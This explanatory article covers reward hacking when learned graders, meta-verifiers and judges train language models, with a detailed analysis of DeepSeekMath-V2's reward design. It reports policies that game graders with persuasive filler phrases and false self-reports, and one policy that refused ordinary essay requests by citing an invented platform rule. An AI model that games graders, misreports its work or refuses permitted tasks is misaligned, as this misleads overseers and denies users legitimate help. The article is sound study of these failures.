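# Learned graders that grade other learned graders in reinforcement learning: how the chains fail and whether they inherit the gaming problem

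## What it means for one learned grader to grade another

In reinforcement learning, a language model makes several attempts at a task, a grader gives each attempt a number called the reward, and a training algorithm changes the model's weights so that, in the words of OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, "high-scoring outputs become more likely and low-scoring ones fade". Researchers call the model in training the policy. The reward is the algorithm's only information about what its designers intended, so the algorithm raises the reward even when the reward measures something else.

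Many current experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and scores each one, then subtracts the group's mean reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers that scored above the mean more likely and those below it less likely.

Suppose four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the accepted answer gets a push of +1.73 and each of the others a push of −0.58. The pushes are the same whether the accepted answer is right or wrong. If all four score 1, every push is zero, so the model learns nothing from a grader that accepts everything. But if a grader wrongly accepts one trick, training reinforces that trick as soon as one sample in a group contains it and the others fail.

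When a task has a short, known answer, a fixed rule can grade it. For example, a program can compare the final number with an answer key or run submitted code against tests. Proofs do not fit this scheme. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model can reach the correct number through flawed logic, and that many theorems have no final number to compare. Essays and medical advice fit even less well. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) work with medical and science questions, where a good answer has to be correct, complete, relevant and safe. They use rubrics, lists of weighted criteria written for each question. A language model marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns. An answer that meets criteria worth 5 and 2 points out of a total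 of 10 gets 0.7.

Training needs far more verdicts on such work than people can affordably supply, so developers hand the job to a learned grader, meaning any trained model whose verdict serves as a reward or a label. A verifier is a learned grader that decides whether an answer or a proof is correct, and a judge is one that scores or compares outputs, including on tasks with no checkable answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) think training with learned graders could come to dominate wherever answer keys are missing. They call it natural for a previous-generation model to judge the next one, which would make the grader weaker than the model it grades.

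Any such reward is a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for what the designers want. Reward hacking means raising the proxy while true quality stalls or falls. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute this to compression. A grader reduces an aim with many parts to a single score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score, and optimisation favours whichever is easier to produce. Optimisation also moves the policy towards outputs unlike anything in the grader's training data, where the score is least reliable. When the grader is a language model, they add, the reward inherits that model's blind spots. A blind spot is a kind of error that a grader misses however often one asks it.

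Some of the errors are crude. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites judges that accept non-word symbols, or a generic opening line of reasoning with no answer after it. Other errors develop during training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small model on grade-school mathematics and based the reward on the model's own answer to a single question, "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy rose from roughly 30% to above 90%, about as fast as in a run that used the answer key. With further training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The solutions had filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", which led the evaluator to answer yes.

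### The proxy-against-reference test

Rentschler and Roberts could see the collapse because they had the true answers. Most of what language models write has no true answer to compare against, which made reward hacking easy to notice but hard to measure in the early 2020s. At the time, people usually compared pairs of outputs, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and the policy trained against the reward model. Measuring how far the policy had drifted from what people liked required paying for more comparisons at every stage.

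Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labellers by replacing them with a model. They used a reward model of 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, to label 100,000 pairs of outputs. They then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels to serve as proxies. Finally, they optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model, whose scores did not influence the optimisation. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose for a while, then flattened and fell.

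They fitted curves to the fall. The horizontal axis, d, is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of outputs has moved from where it started. For best-of-n sampling, where one draws n outputs and keeps the one the proxy likes best, the gold score follows

R = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it follows

R = d(α − β log d).

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly exploitation reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing data for n up to 1,000, and it still held at n = 60,000. Larger proxies gave higher gold scores. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the standard precaution, worked about as well as stopping early, though they warned that this result might depend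 on their settings.

They could not determine how the curve depends on the amount of data used to train the proxy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. It found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted divergence. The amount of optimisation that a proxy can bear thus grows only with the logarithm of its training data, so each tenfold increase in labels raises it by the same fixed amount. This makes more data an expensive remedy for hacking and gives developers a reason to look for a different one.

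It has since become standard to train on one grader, score the results with a better reference, and check whether the two scores diverge. Kenton and colleagues use answer keys that the reward never touches as the reference, while Mahmoud and colleagues use a panel of three frontier models from different companies. In the 2022 experiment, the gold score was the truth by definition, since the proxies had learned only from it. When a strong judge stands in for real quality, researchers have to assume that the judge measures that quality accurately.

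### Four ways to add a grader

If one grader has exploitable errors, a second might catch them. The simplest of several forms developers have tried is to require multiple graders to accept the same output. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, have a verifier read each university-level proof eight separate times and accept it only if all eight readings do, because a subtle flaw may show up in only some of them. If each reading passes 30% of flawed proofs and the readings err independently, all eight pass a flawed proof less than once in 10,000 times. *Odds Law* (2026) bases its guarantees for stacked verifiers on that kind of independence. But if the flaw is in the verifier's blind spot, all eight readings pass it, and the other seven add nothing to the first. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) observes that the errors that remain after several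 checks are the ones selected for fooling the verifier.

Kong and colleagues use the rule to score a benchmark. In a training run, the joint verdict would be the policy's reward. Rentschler and Roberts tried a softer version, averaging the log-probabilities of "yes" from four models, and the policy found phrasing that most of them endorsed.

A meta-verifier checks a grader's report as well as the output being graded. Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026), in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, call such models "judges of judges". For example, a verifier might correctly fail a proof that divides by x without ruling out x = 0, but blame a faulty induction that appears nowhere in the proof. If the reward depended only on matching an expert's mark, the verifier would receive it in full. The meta-verifier reads the problem, the proof and the report, finds no induction in the proof,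 and cuts the reward. DeepSeekMath-V2 trains a verifier this way, then uses it to reward a policy for writing proofs.

When the added model is a critic, it writes objections instead of giving a verdict, and a judge reads them before deciding. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the policy might solve a competition problem and the critic might reply that the third line drops a minus sign. The judge then votes eight times. If six votes favor the solution, the policy gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Since both rewards come from the same judge, the critic can exploit a weakness in that judge as much as the policy can.

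In the last arrangement, a small judge learns to imitate a large one and can take its place, because large judges are slow and expensive to run on every training sample. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, score outputs from 0 to 9, and trained judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on those scores. For judges that reason before they answer, part of the training was reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 − (error)²/81. A small judge that gives a 5 where the large one gave a 7 earns about 0.95. This is the 2022 design with newer models as both graders.

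| Arrangement | Who learns | Who stays frozen | What the graders read | Where an outside check enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several graders must all accept | Policy | All graders | Problem and output | Expert annotations, which train the verifier beforehand |
| Meta-verifier, verifier, policy | Each in turn, from the top down | Each grader while the model below it learns | Verifier: problem and proof. Meta-verifier: those and the verifier's report | Expert marks on proofs and on reports |
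| Critic and judge | Policy and critic, which share weights | Judge | Question, solution and critique | Answer key, for measurement only |
| Large judge, small judge, policy | Small judge, then policy | Large judge throughout, small judge while the policy learns | Both: instruction and output | Nowhere in the training or the scores |

An outside check is a standard that no model in the chain produced, such as an expert label, a reference answer, a fixed rule or a formal proof checker. In all four arrangements, the quality judgments used to train the policy come only from learned graders. Experts may have shaped those graders, but no expert or answer key would stop the policy from learning a trick that the graders score highly.

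### Inheriting the problem and hiding it

A chain of graders inherits the gaming problem if optimisation still finds outputs that every learned grader accepts and an outside check rejects. One can test this on tasks that have an outside check by leaving that check out of the reward. The test involves training a policy against the chain, saving copies along the way, collecting the outputs that all the graders accept, and counting how many the outside check rejects.

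The count has to come from the trained policy's outputs. A chain's false-accept rate, the share of wrong outputs it passes as right, is a poor guide if it was measured on outputs from before training. Suppose the chain accepts a certain trick nine times in ten. If the untrained policy uses the trick once in a thousand outputs, the chain accepts it in fewer than one output per thousand, and an audit could easily miss it. If the trained policy uses it half the time, the chain accepts it in 45 of every hundred outputs. Training has increased the exposure, which is the frequency of the trick multiplied by the rate at which the graders accept it, without any change in the graders.

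The length of training is also part of the result. In Liu and colleagues' runs with reasoning judges, which lasted up to 1,200 steps, scores from the large judge rose slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbed sharply. An experiment half as long would have missed the study's most important finding, which was how the scores had gone up.

Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that one policy had stopped answering requests. When asked for an essay on personal habits, it refused, cited a made-up platform rule against writing essays, and added a note praising the refusal. All 100 outputs they inspected from this policy followed the same pattern. The small judge and the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, both gave these outputs nearly full marks. The two judges' scores never diverged, so the standard test detected no reward hacking.

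A chain hides the problem when measured hacking falls but true hacking does not. Suppose that with a single judge, a monitoring model flags 20% of outputs as hacks and experts find 25%. Developers add a second judge and train again, and the monitor now flags 2%. If experts find 5%, the second judge has reduced the problem, but the chain still inherits some of it. If experts find 25% again, the policy has switched to tricks that both the judges and the monitor miss, and the developers are worse off because they believe the problem is under control.

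A reference can miss hacks for more ordinary reasons than a fake refusal. Mahmoud and colleagues count a credit from the training verifier as wrong only when all three members of their panel reject it, so a trick that fools even one member goes uncounted. They describe their figures as lower bounds. They also distinguish a verifier that misapplies a rubric from a rubric that leaves something out. Using a better verifier or adding more verifiers cannot fix an omission in the rubric they all use. In one comparison, judges with the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the model from before training.

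Graders can also do hidden damage by rejecting good outputs. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Rome for the Roman Republic. The model trained with that judge then refused to answer 98% of new questions about former-state capitals it had known before training. Its accuracy and overall refusal rate looked no different from those of models whose graders had rejected answers at random. A majority vote of five judges produced nearly the same loss, because the judges shared the same doubt about these answers.

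Only an outside check, such as an answer key, can show whether gaming has been reduced or only hidden, and such checks are scarce in the areas where learned graders are most wanted. Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics because it has answer keys, but deliberately kept the key out of the reward, remarking that anyone who had such labels in practice would simply train on them. Much of the firmest evidence on chains of graders comes from tasks like this. It applies to essays or medical advice to the extent that judges make similar errors there, which is hard to establish without an answer key.

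## DeepSeekMath-V2: a proof verifier trained by a second verifier

In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeekMath-V2, an open model that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary prose. DeepSeek trained its own verifier and meta-verifier because models trained only to reach the right final number often accepted obviously flawed proofs.

Shao and colleagues first collected 17,503 problems from the contest pages of Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the proofs. Its proofs tended to be short and contain many errors, so the team had it revise them over several rounds. Mathematicians then scored a random sample, giving 1 to complete and rigorous proofs, 0.5 to proofs with sound logic but minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to proofs with a fatal error or a critical gap.

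The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a model solution. It writes a report on the issues it finds and ends with a score on the same scale. If s is the expert's mark and s′ the verifier's score, the report earns

R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|),

where R_format is 1 if the report has the required layout and 0 otherwise. When the experts gave a proof 0, a report that also gives it 0 earns the full reward of 1, a report that gives it 0.5 earns half, and a report that gives it 1 earns nothing.

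### Right scores for invented reasons

This reward doesn't depend on the reasons in the report, so a verifier can earn all of it even if the flaws it cites are invented, as in the earlier example of the faulty induction. Shao and colleagues call this a "critical vulnerability".

A verifier can earn much of the reward by guessing. Suppose that out of every ten proofs, the experts give six a 0, two a 0.5 and two a 1. A verifier that scores every proof 0 earns 0.7 on average, and it has to put some objection in each report. *OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) describes the same weakness in verifiers that check images, where a reward for the verdict alone lets the verifier guess or rely on superficial patterns.

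False objections matter even when the verifier's scores are correct, because DeepSeek also uses the verifier's written reports. In the simplest version of the policy's training, the reward is just the verifier's score, so a verifier with perfect scores and invented reasons would work as well as one with real reasons. However, the policy also revises its proofs in response to the reports, and a false objection wastes a revision or damages a sound proof. The reports later help to label new training data, where a false objection would label a good proof as bad. Scores that rest on surface features may also become inaccurate once training changes how the policy writes.

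### Adding the meta-verifier

DeepSeek's remedy was to have experts grade the reports themselves with 0, 0.5 or 1. Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier to predict those grades, with the same kind of reward as the verifier, and then trained the verifier again with the meta-verifier's score as an extra factor:

R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta.

R_meta depends mostly on whether the flaws that a report names are real. A report gets 0 if none of them are real and 0.5 if only some are. If all of them are real, or the report names no flaws, the meta-verifier checks the wording and whether the report's score fits its findings, then gives 1 or 0.5.

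For example, a proof of an inequality in three positive numbers a, b and c might open by assuming a ≥ b ≥ c. If the expression stays the same when the letters rotate but changes when two of them swap places, this assumption covers only half of the possible orderings, and the experts would give the proof 0. Four reports on this proof would earn the following.

| Report | Its score | R_score | R_meta | Reward without meta term | Reward with meta term |
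|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the false assumption about the ordering | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Names the false assumption and an algebra slip that does not exist | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Names only the nonexistent slip | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Finds nothing wrong | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If these four reports form one group in GRPO, the first three each get an advantage of +0.58 without the meta term, and the last gets −1.73. With the meta term, the advantages are +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. Training then makes the purely invented objection less likely, whereas without the meta term it would reinforce that objection as strongly as the real one. Because the terms multiply, good reasons cannot make up for a wrong score.

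In the last row, the report missed a fatal error and still gets a meta score of 1. DeepSeek intended this, and in the prompt it instructs the meta-verifier to accept a report that finds no defects, "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof. The meta-verifier checks for false alarms, and catching missed flaws is left to the score term, which needs an expert's mark or a substitute for one.

This is a serious limitation for preventing gaming. A policy gains reward when the verifier misses a flaw and loses reward when the verifier invents one. The second grader corrects invented flaws but does nothing directly about missed ones, which are the errors a policy can exploit.

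The formula may even slightly encourage the verifier to pass flawed proofs. This follows from the arithmetic, and DeepSeek did not report observing it. Suppose the experts gave a proof 0.5 for a minor gap. If the verifier reports no problems and scores the proof 1, its reward is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If it scores the proof 0.5, it gets 1 if the gap it names is real and 0 if it is not. A verifier that suspects a minor gap but cannot locate it therefore does better to pass the proof, unless its best objection is more than 50% likely to be right. Without the meta term, a score of 0.5 would have received the higher reward whether or not the named gap was real. DeepSeek found that adding the meta term did not change the accuracy of the scores, so any such effect was probably small or offset by something else.

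Shao and colleagues trained the improved verifier on both sets of expert grades, so that one model serves as both verifier and meta-verifier, with a different prompt for each role. The policy then starts from that model's weights. From the second round of training onwards, each new verifier starts from a model that combines the previous round's proving and verifying abilities. The meta-verifier therefore probably has similar blind spots to the verifier and the policy.

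### What the policy earns

The policy's basic reward is the verifier's score for its proof, R_Y. DeepSeek wanted more from it, because a hard olympiad problem often takes several attempts and the policy has to know when to keep revising. When Shao and colleagues asked it for a proof and an assessment of that proof in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made the policy append a self-report in the verifier's format, and changed the reward to

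R = R_format × (0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z), with R_Z = (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta.

Here s′ is the score the policy gives its own proof, and R_meta is the meta score of its self-report. The symbol s, which was an expert's mark in the verifier's training, is now the verifier's score.

When the verifier is right, the incentives are sensible. A correct proof with a correct self-report earns 1. A flawed proof earns 0.24 if the policy accurately reports the flaw, and 0 if the policy scores the proof as 1. DeepSeek reinforced these incentives with a warning in the prompt: "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!"

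But suppose the proof has a flaw that the verifier misses. What follows is derived from the formula, not observed. It assumes that the meta-verifier follows its instructions and so gives a meta score of 1 both to a self-report that lists no flaws and to one that accurately names a real flaw.

| Self-report on a flawed proof | Verifier catches the flaw (s = 0) | Verifier misses the flaw (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
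| Calls the proof perfect (s′ = 1) | 0 | 1.00 |
| Names the flaw (s′ = 0) | 0.24 | 0.76 |

In the right-hand column, the false claim receives a reward of 0.76 × 1 + 0.24 × 1 = 1, the same as a correct proof. The honest self-report receives only 0.76, because its score disagrees with the verifier's. If q is the chance that the verifier misses the flaw, the expected reward is q for calling the proof perfect and 0.24 + 0.52q for naming the flaw. The false claim therefore has the higher expected reward when q exceeds one half. Changing the weights would not change this threshold, since R_Y is the same whichever self-report the policy writes.

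The self-report term therefore rewards the policy for predicting the verifier's score, which amounts to honesty only where the verifier is accurate. The policy gains more by getting a flawed proof past the verifier, which raises the reward from at most 0.24 to at least 0.76, whatever the self-report contains.

One of DeepSeek's experiments seems to bear on whether any of this happened, but cannot settle it. On 31 problems from the shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the policy revised its own proofs in 32 separate threads, and Shao and colleagues picked the proof that the policy had scored highest. The verifier scored the chosen proofs above the thread average, but this shows only that the policy's self-reports agree with the verifier, which is what the policy had been trained for. Shao and colleagues also remark that on contest problems the model failed to solve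 fully, it typically identified the real issues in its proofs. This is more reassuring, but they give no figures.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication. It largely followed DeepSeek's reward design in training NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra to write proofs, but changed the weights on the proof score and the self-report from 0.76 and 0.24 to 1 and 0. A false self-report therefore earns no reward, and the meta-verifier is no longer part of the policy's reward. A flawed proof still earns a reward of 1 if the verifier accepts it.

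### Labels without experts

As the policy improved, its errors became subtler and experts needed longer to find them. DeepSeek first gave the experts several verifier reports per proof to speed up their work. It then automated the labelling, reasoning that repeated readings catch more flaws and that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one.

For each new proof, the verifier writes n independent reports. The meta-verifier makes m assessments of each report that claims a flaw, and the report counts as valid if a majority of them confirm it. If at least k of the reports that gave the proof its lowest score are valid, that score becomes the proof's label. If no report of a flaw is valid, the label is 1, for a correct proof. DeepSeek discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts. Shao and colleagues do not give the values of n, m and k. In the last two rounds of training,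 this procedure replaced human annotation entirely.

The meta-verifier is valuable because many readings of a proof are useful only if false objections are filtered out. Suppose a verifier invents a flaw in 5% of its readings of sound proofs. Over 64 readings, 96% of the sound proofs would draw at least one false objection, and a rule that uses the lowest score would mislabel nearly all of them. Moshkov and colleagues had no such filter. During their search, they accepted a proof only if all 16 readings gave it full marks. On a test set of 300 mostly difficult proofs, this rule rejected 81% of those that a panel of outside models considered correct. That was acceptable in their search because a rejected proof stays in the pool for revision. But if the same rule supplied training labels, the next verifier would learn to treat most of those proofs as flawed.

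The filter does not help with flaws that no report mentions. Suppose DeepSeek runs the procedure on 1,000 proofs, 500 of them flawed. In 50 of the flawed proofs, the verifier never finds the flaw, however many times it reads them. For each of the other 450, every reading has an independent 20% chance of finding the flaw. Assume, in the procedure's favor, that the meta-verifier confirms every real flaw and that there are no false alarms. Each further reading then reduces the number of missed proofs among the 450 by a fifth on average, but the other 50 are still missed.

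| Readings per proof | Flawed proofs that get the label "correct" | Their share of all "correct" labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 410 | 45% |
| 4 | 234 | 32% |
| 16 | 63 | 11% |
| 64 | 50 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 9% |

The choice of k does not affect these counts, because one confirmed flaw prevents a proof from being labeled "correct". A better meta-verifier does not help either, because the procedure never sends it a report on any of the 50.

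The labels then train the next verifier. If it finds the flaw in one of the 50 and scores the proof 0, its score reward is 1 − |0 − 1| = 0, whereas it earns the full reward if it misses the flaw. The procedure thus penalises a verifier for finding flaws that its predecessor missed. The policy trains against the same verifier, so it is rewarded for producing more proofs of this kind. If 250 of the 500 flawed proofs in the next round fell in the blind spot, the procedure would label all 250 correct, even with 64 readings of each.

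Shao and colleagues write that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks, but again they give no figures. High agreement would not rule out the problem. In the example with 64 readings, 950 of the 1,000 labels are right, so an expert who checked 100 at random would disagree with about five. The share of proofs labeled "correct" that experts reject would be more informative.

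The last rounds may have needed no human labels because the verifier had become reliable. In his notes on the paper, Albert Tam raises another possibility, that the policy had stopped producing proofs that challenged the verifier. If the policy had moved into the blind spot, the procedure would produce much the same results, because the readings would still raise few objections.

The fifty proofs are invented, but Moshkov and colleagues found a real proof like them. They had three versions of Nemotron each read all 300 of their proofs eight times. One proof got full marks in all 24 readings, although it relied on a symmetry that did not hold and a counterexample refutes its result. Three versions of the same base model are not very independent graders, and DeepSeek's procedure has even less variety because one model does all the readings.

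Different training did help with other errors. When Moshkov and colleagues required a proof to pass all eight readings by their most selective version, 4.5% of the proofs that the outside panel considered wrong still passed. Adding eight readings by a version with different training cut this to 1.1%. Adding eight more by the third and most lenient version removed two correct proofs and no wrong ones.

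### How strong the evidence is

DeepSeek's only direct measurement of the meta-verifier's effect is that the quality score of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held out from training. The meta-verifier assigned those scores, and the verifier had just been trained to raise them. In the terms of Gao and colleagues' experiment, the proxy score rose, but there is no gold score to compare it with. Experts had graded reports to train the meta-verifier and could have graded a sample from before and after the verifier trained against it, but Shao and colleagues report no such comparison. The reports may well have become more truthful, but they may also have become shorter and safer, since a report with one certain objection scores higher than one that adds two doubtful objections.

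The accuracy of the verifier's scores, which DeepSeek could check against expert marks, stayed the same. These scores are the policy's main reward, so the published figures give no reason to think the meta-verifier made that reward harder to exploit. It seems to have improved the part of the verifier's report that guides revision and labelling.

Some of the results for the finished policy have the same weakness. On 91 problems at the level of China's national high-school league, DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category. DeepSeek's own verifier graded each proof eight times, and the majority verdict decided whether it was correct. Only DeepSeekMath-V2 had been trained to satisfy that verifier, so the comparison favours it to an unknown degree.

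The contest results are much better evidence, because mathematicians graded the proofs. DeepSeek ran a long search on each problem, starting with 64 proofs and 64 verifier reports on each proof. It rewrote the best proofs to address the objections, and stopped when a proof passed in all 64 reports or after 16 rounds. The mathematicians then graded the highest-scoring proof. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO, and four problems and part of a fifth from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, and the best human score was 90.

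A policy that had learned only to fool its verifier could not have produced these proofs. Any gaming that took place did not stop the model from becoming very good at olympiad mathematics. But the contests are a weak test for rare blind spots in the verifier. The model fully solved twenty problems, each with a proof that passed all 64 readings. Even if one in twenty such proofs were wrong, all twenty would be correct about 36% of the time. The grading also covers only the proofs selected by a long search, not the others that the verifier accepted during training.

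A learned grader later scored DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs about 12 points higher than human experts did. The proofs were for the harder half of IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems, and the human graders gave them 61.9%. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale graded the same proofs 64 times each, with an average score of 73.8%. This grader was closely related to the model it graded, since DeepSeek had trained it with the dataset and reward method of DeepSeekMath-V2, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). When the NVIDIA team changed the rule so that a single grade of 0 failed a proof, the score fell to 57.7%, close to the human figure. They adopted this rule after seeing the gap, so the close match is not independent evidence that the rule works. It does suggest that many of the over-marked proofs had flaws the grader could find in at least one of its 64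 attempts.

The 2026 IMO offered a cleaner test because official graders marked the proofs from Moshkov and colleagues' NVIDIA system. It scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold medal threshold. Its internal verifier had estimated about 32, and so did a panel of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, which graded the proofs afterwards and had played no part in training or search. The difference came entirely from Problems 3 and 6, where both the verifier and the panel gave too much credit to proofs that the official graders awarded one point each. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to "a shared blind spot in model-based verification". The error was small, but anyone who had used the outside panel as the reference would have concluded that the internal verifier was almost exactly right.

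### The missing ablation, and what came later

The obvious experiment is to train the whole system with and without the meta-verifier and have experts grade both policies. Shao and colleagues do not report one. Their appendices contain the prompts for proving, verifying, meta-verifying and refining, but no further results. In the notes, Tam also wants to know how much the meta-verifier helped.

The closest substitute comes from work on images, in which Zhang and colleagues trained two models to judge whether a picture matches its description and to locate the error if it does not. They used DeepSeek's scheme of multiplying the reward for the verdict by a reward for the reasons. The models' scores on a benchmark of such judgments rose from 0.650 to 0.661 and from 0.654 to 0.671. These small gains are relative to the models before training. Without a run that rewarded verdicts alone, we cannot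 tell how much of the improvement came from rewarding the reasons.

Zhang and colleagues blame multiplying the reward for verdicts by the reward for reasons. When the verdict is wrong, the product is zero, so the verifier learns nothing about its reasons from that example. At 65% accuracy, this happens in about a third of examples. The team got slightly better results, 0.668 and 0.680, by rewarding verdicts and reasons on separate copies of the data. DeepSeek's product has the same problem, but less severely, because a score that is off by 0.5 still earns half credit. The image study is only partly comparable to work on proofs, because its main results relied on a fixed rule with an answer key, which measured how well the region a model marked overlapped with an annotated one. Zhang and colleagues chose this rule partly because they consider learned meta-verifiers highly vulnerable to reward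 hacking. Kong and colleagues, who work with proofs, likewise gave their meta-verifier the experts' findings to compare against.

No one has quite replicated the full chain either. Moshkov and colleagues trained one version of their model by imitation on some 415,000 examples, about 52,000 of them meta-verification. The version trained by reinforcement learning started from the general Nemotron model and was not trained on those examples at that stage. Their system won gold with a meta-verifier in a minor role, which suggests that a strong prover does not need one in the policy's reward. The meta-verifier may still have helped DeepSeek, because NVIDIA started from a stronger model and generated its proof examples with a later DeepSeek model. *QED-Nano* (2026) describes a different method for training a small, 4-billion-parameter prover. Its developers gave the grader a marking scheme for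 each problem, and chose among candidate graders before training by comparing their marks with reference grades.

DeepSeek kept using the method. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, an experimental general reasoning model from December 2025, scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO and 102 out of 126 on that year's China Mathematical Olympiad. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) merges the roles further. For tasks without a checkable answer, the policy itself grades outputs against rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it to write and to judge at the same time. DeepSeek writes that this makes scoring highly robust and needs only a small set of human annotations. But because the same model does both, it may well miss the same errors when grading that it missed when writing.

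For its most demanding mathematics, DeepSeek instead relied on formal verification. In the V4 system's attempt at the 2025 Putnam, the model wrote proofs in prose and filtered them by self-verification, as in DeepSeekMath-V2. An agent then used the surviving proofs to guide its formal proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. DeepSeek counted a problem as solved only if a strict formal checker accepted the result, so a flawed prose proof that got past the learned grader could waste the agent's time but not earn points. The system scored 120 out of 120.

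## Where the top grader gets its standard: answer keys, rules or its own judgement

DeepSeek used a meta-verifier to check its verifier, but no other model checked the meta-verifier. Every chain of learned graders ends in a top grader that no other model checks. The top grader's mistakes become training signal for the models below it. It may compare a report with an expert's notes or rely on its own judgement alone. Some developers replace the top grader with a fixed rule.

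### Comparing reports with an expert's notes

Kong and colleagues built VerifierBench, one half of AdvancedMathBench, to test how well models check proofs. They had mathematicians annotate 888 proofs written by language models. For each flawed proof, the mathematicians recorded the first fatal error, meaning one that breaks the whole argument, and any smaller, repairable errors before it. They also added a comment explaining what was wrong.

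One of the proofs is meant to show that a circle is the shortest curve enclosing a given area. The reasoning is that a shortest curve must have constant curvature, which only a circle has, so the circle is shortest. The expert marked this conclusion as a fatal error because the proof never shows that a shortest curve exists. An earlier step also contains a sign-convention error, which is easy to fix.

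A verifier has to find the gap in a proof itself, but the meta-verifier, gpt-oss-120b, receives the expert's notes. It only has to decide whether the verifier's report identifies the same step as the notes, for the same reason. Its prompt tells it to treat the notes as the truth and "not re-grade the proof independently". It agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time.

Without the notes, gpt-oss-120b is a poor judge of proofs. As a verifier, it accepted 95.2% of the valid proofs but rejected only 38.7% of the flawed ones, and its score on flawed proofs fell to 32.0 when its reasons were also graded. Only about 2% of its own attempts at doctoral-level problems succeeded. Across eleven models, those that wrote more correct proofs also tended to reject more flawed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78. With the expert's notes, then, a model could grade reports on mathematics that it could not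 do. DeepSeek's meta-verifier had no such notes and had to work out for itself whether a reported flaw was real, so the 96.7% figure is little evidence of how reliable it was.

Grading the reasons as well as the verdicts lowered the eleven models' average score on flawed proofs by 12.3 points, from 57.5 to 45.2. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 18 points. These figures understate how often the reasons were poor, because the scoring gives partial credit:

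| Report on a flawed proof | Credit |
|---|---|
| Finds every relevant error, with no serious false alarms | 1 |
| Finds the fatal error, but misses smaller ones or adds minor false alarms | 0.75 |
| Rejects the proof, but misses the fatal error or relies on false alarms | 0.5 |
| Accepts the proof | 0 |

The averages imply that a correct rejection earned about 0.79. The imperfect reports made up 86% of the correct rejections if they all earned 0.75, and 43% if they all earned 0.5. So at least four in ten correct rejections came with incomplete or wrong reasons.

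Kong and colleagues used the same credits as the reward for training their own verifier. They trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, on about 2,000 expert annotations. Their reward is less strict than DeepSeek's, which is zero for a correct rejection with a purely invented reason.

In principle, this reward still makes a verifier somewhat lenient. Suppose the verifier assigns probability p to a proof being flawed but cannot find the flaw. It earns 0.5p on average if it rejects the proof, and 1 − p if it accepts. Accepting earns more unless p is above two thirds, whereas with a reward for the verdict alone the threshold would be one half. But when Kong and colleagues compared the two rewards on 94 proofs held out from training, the verifier rewarded for giving good reasons was stricter.

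| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Reward for verdict and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| With more annotated hard proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| With repaired, valid proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
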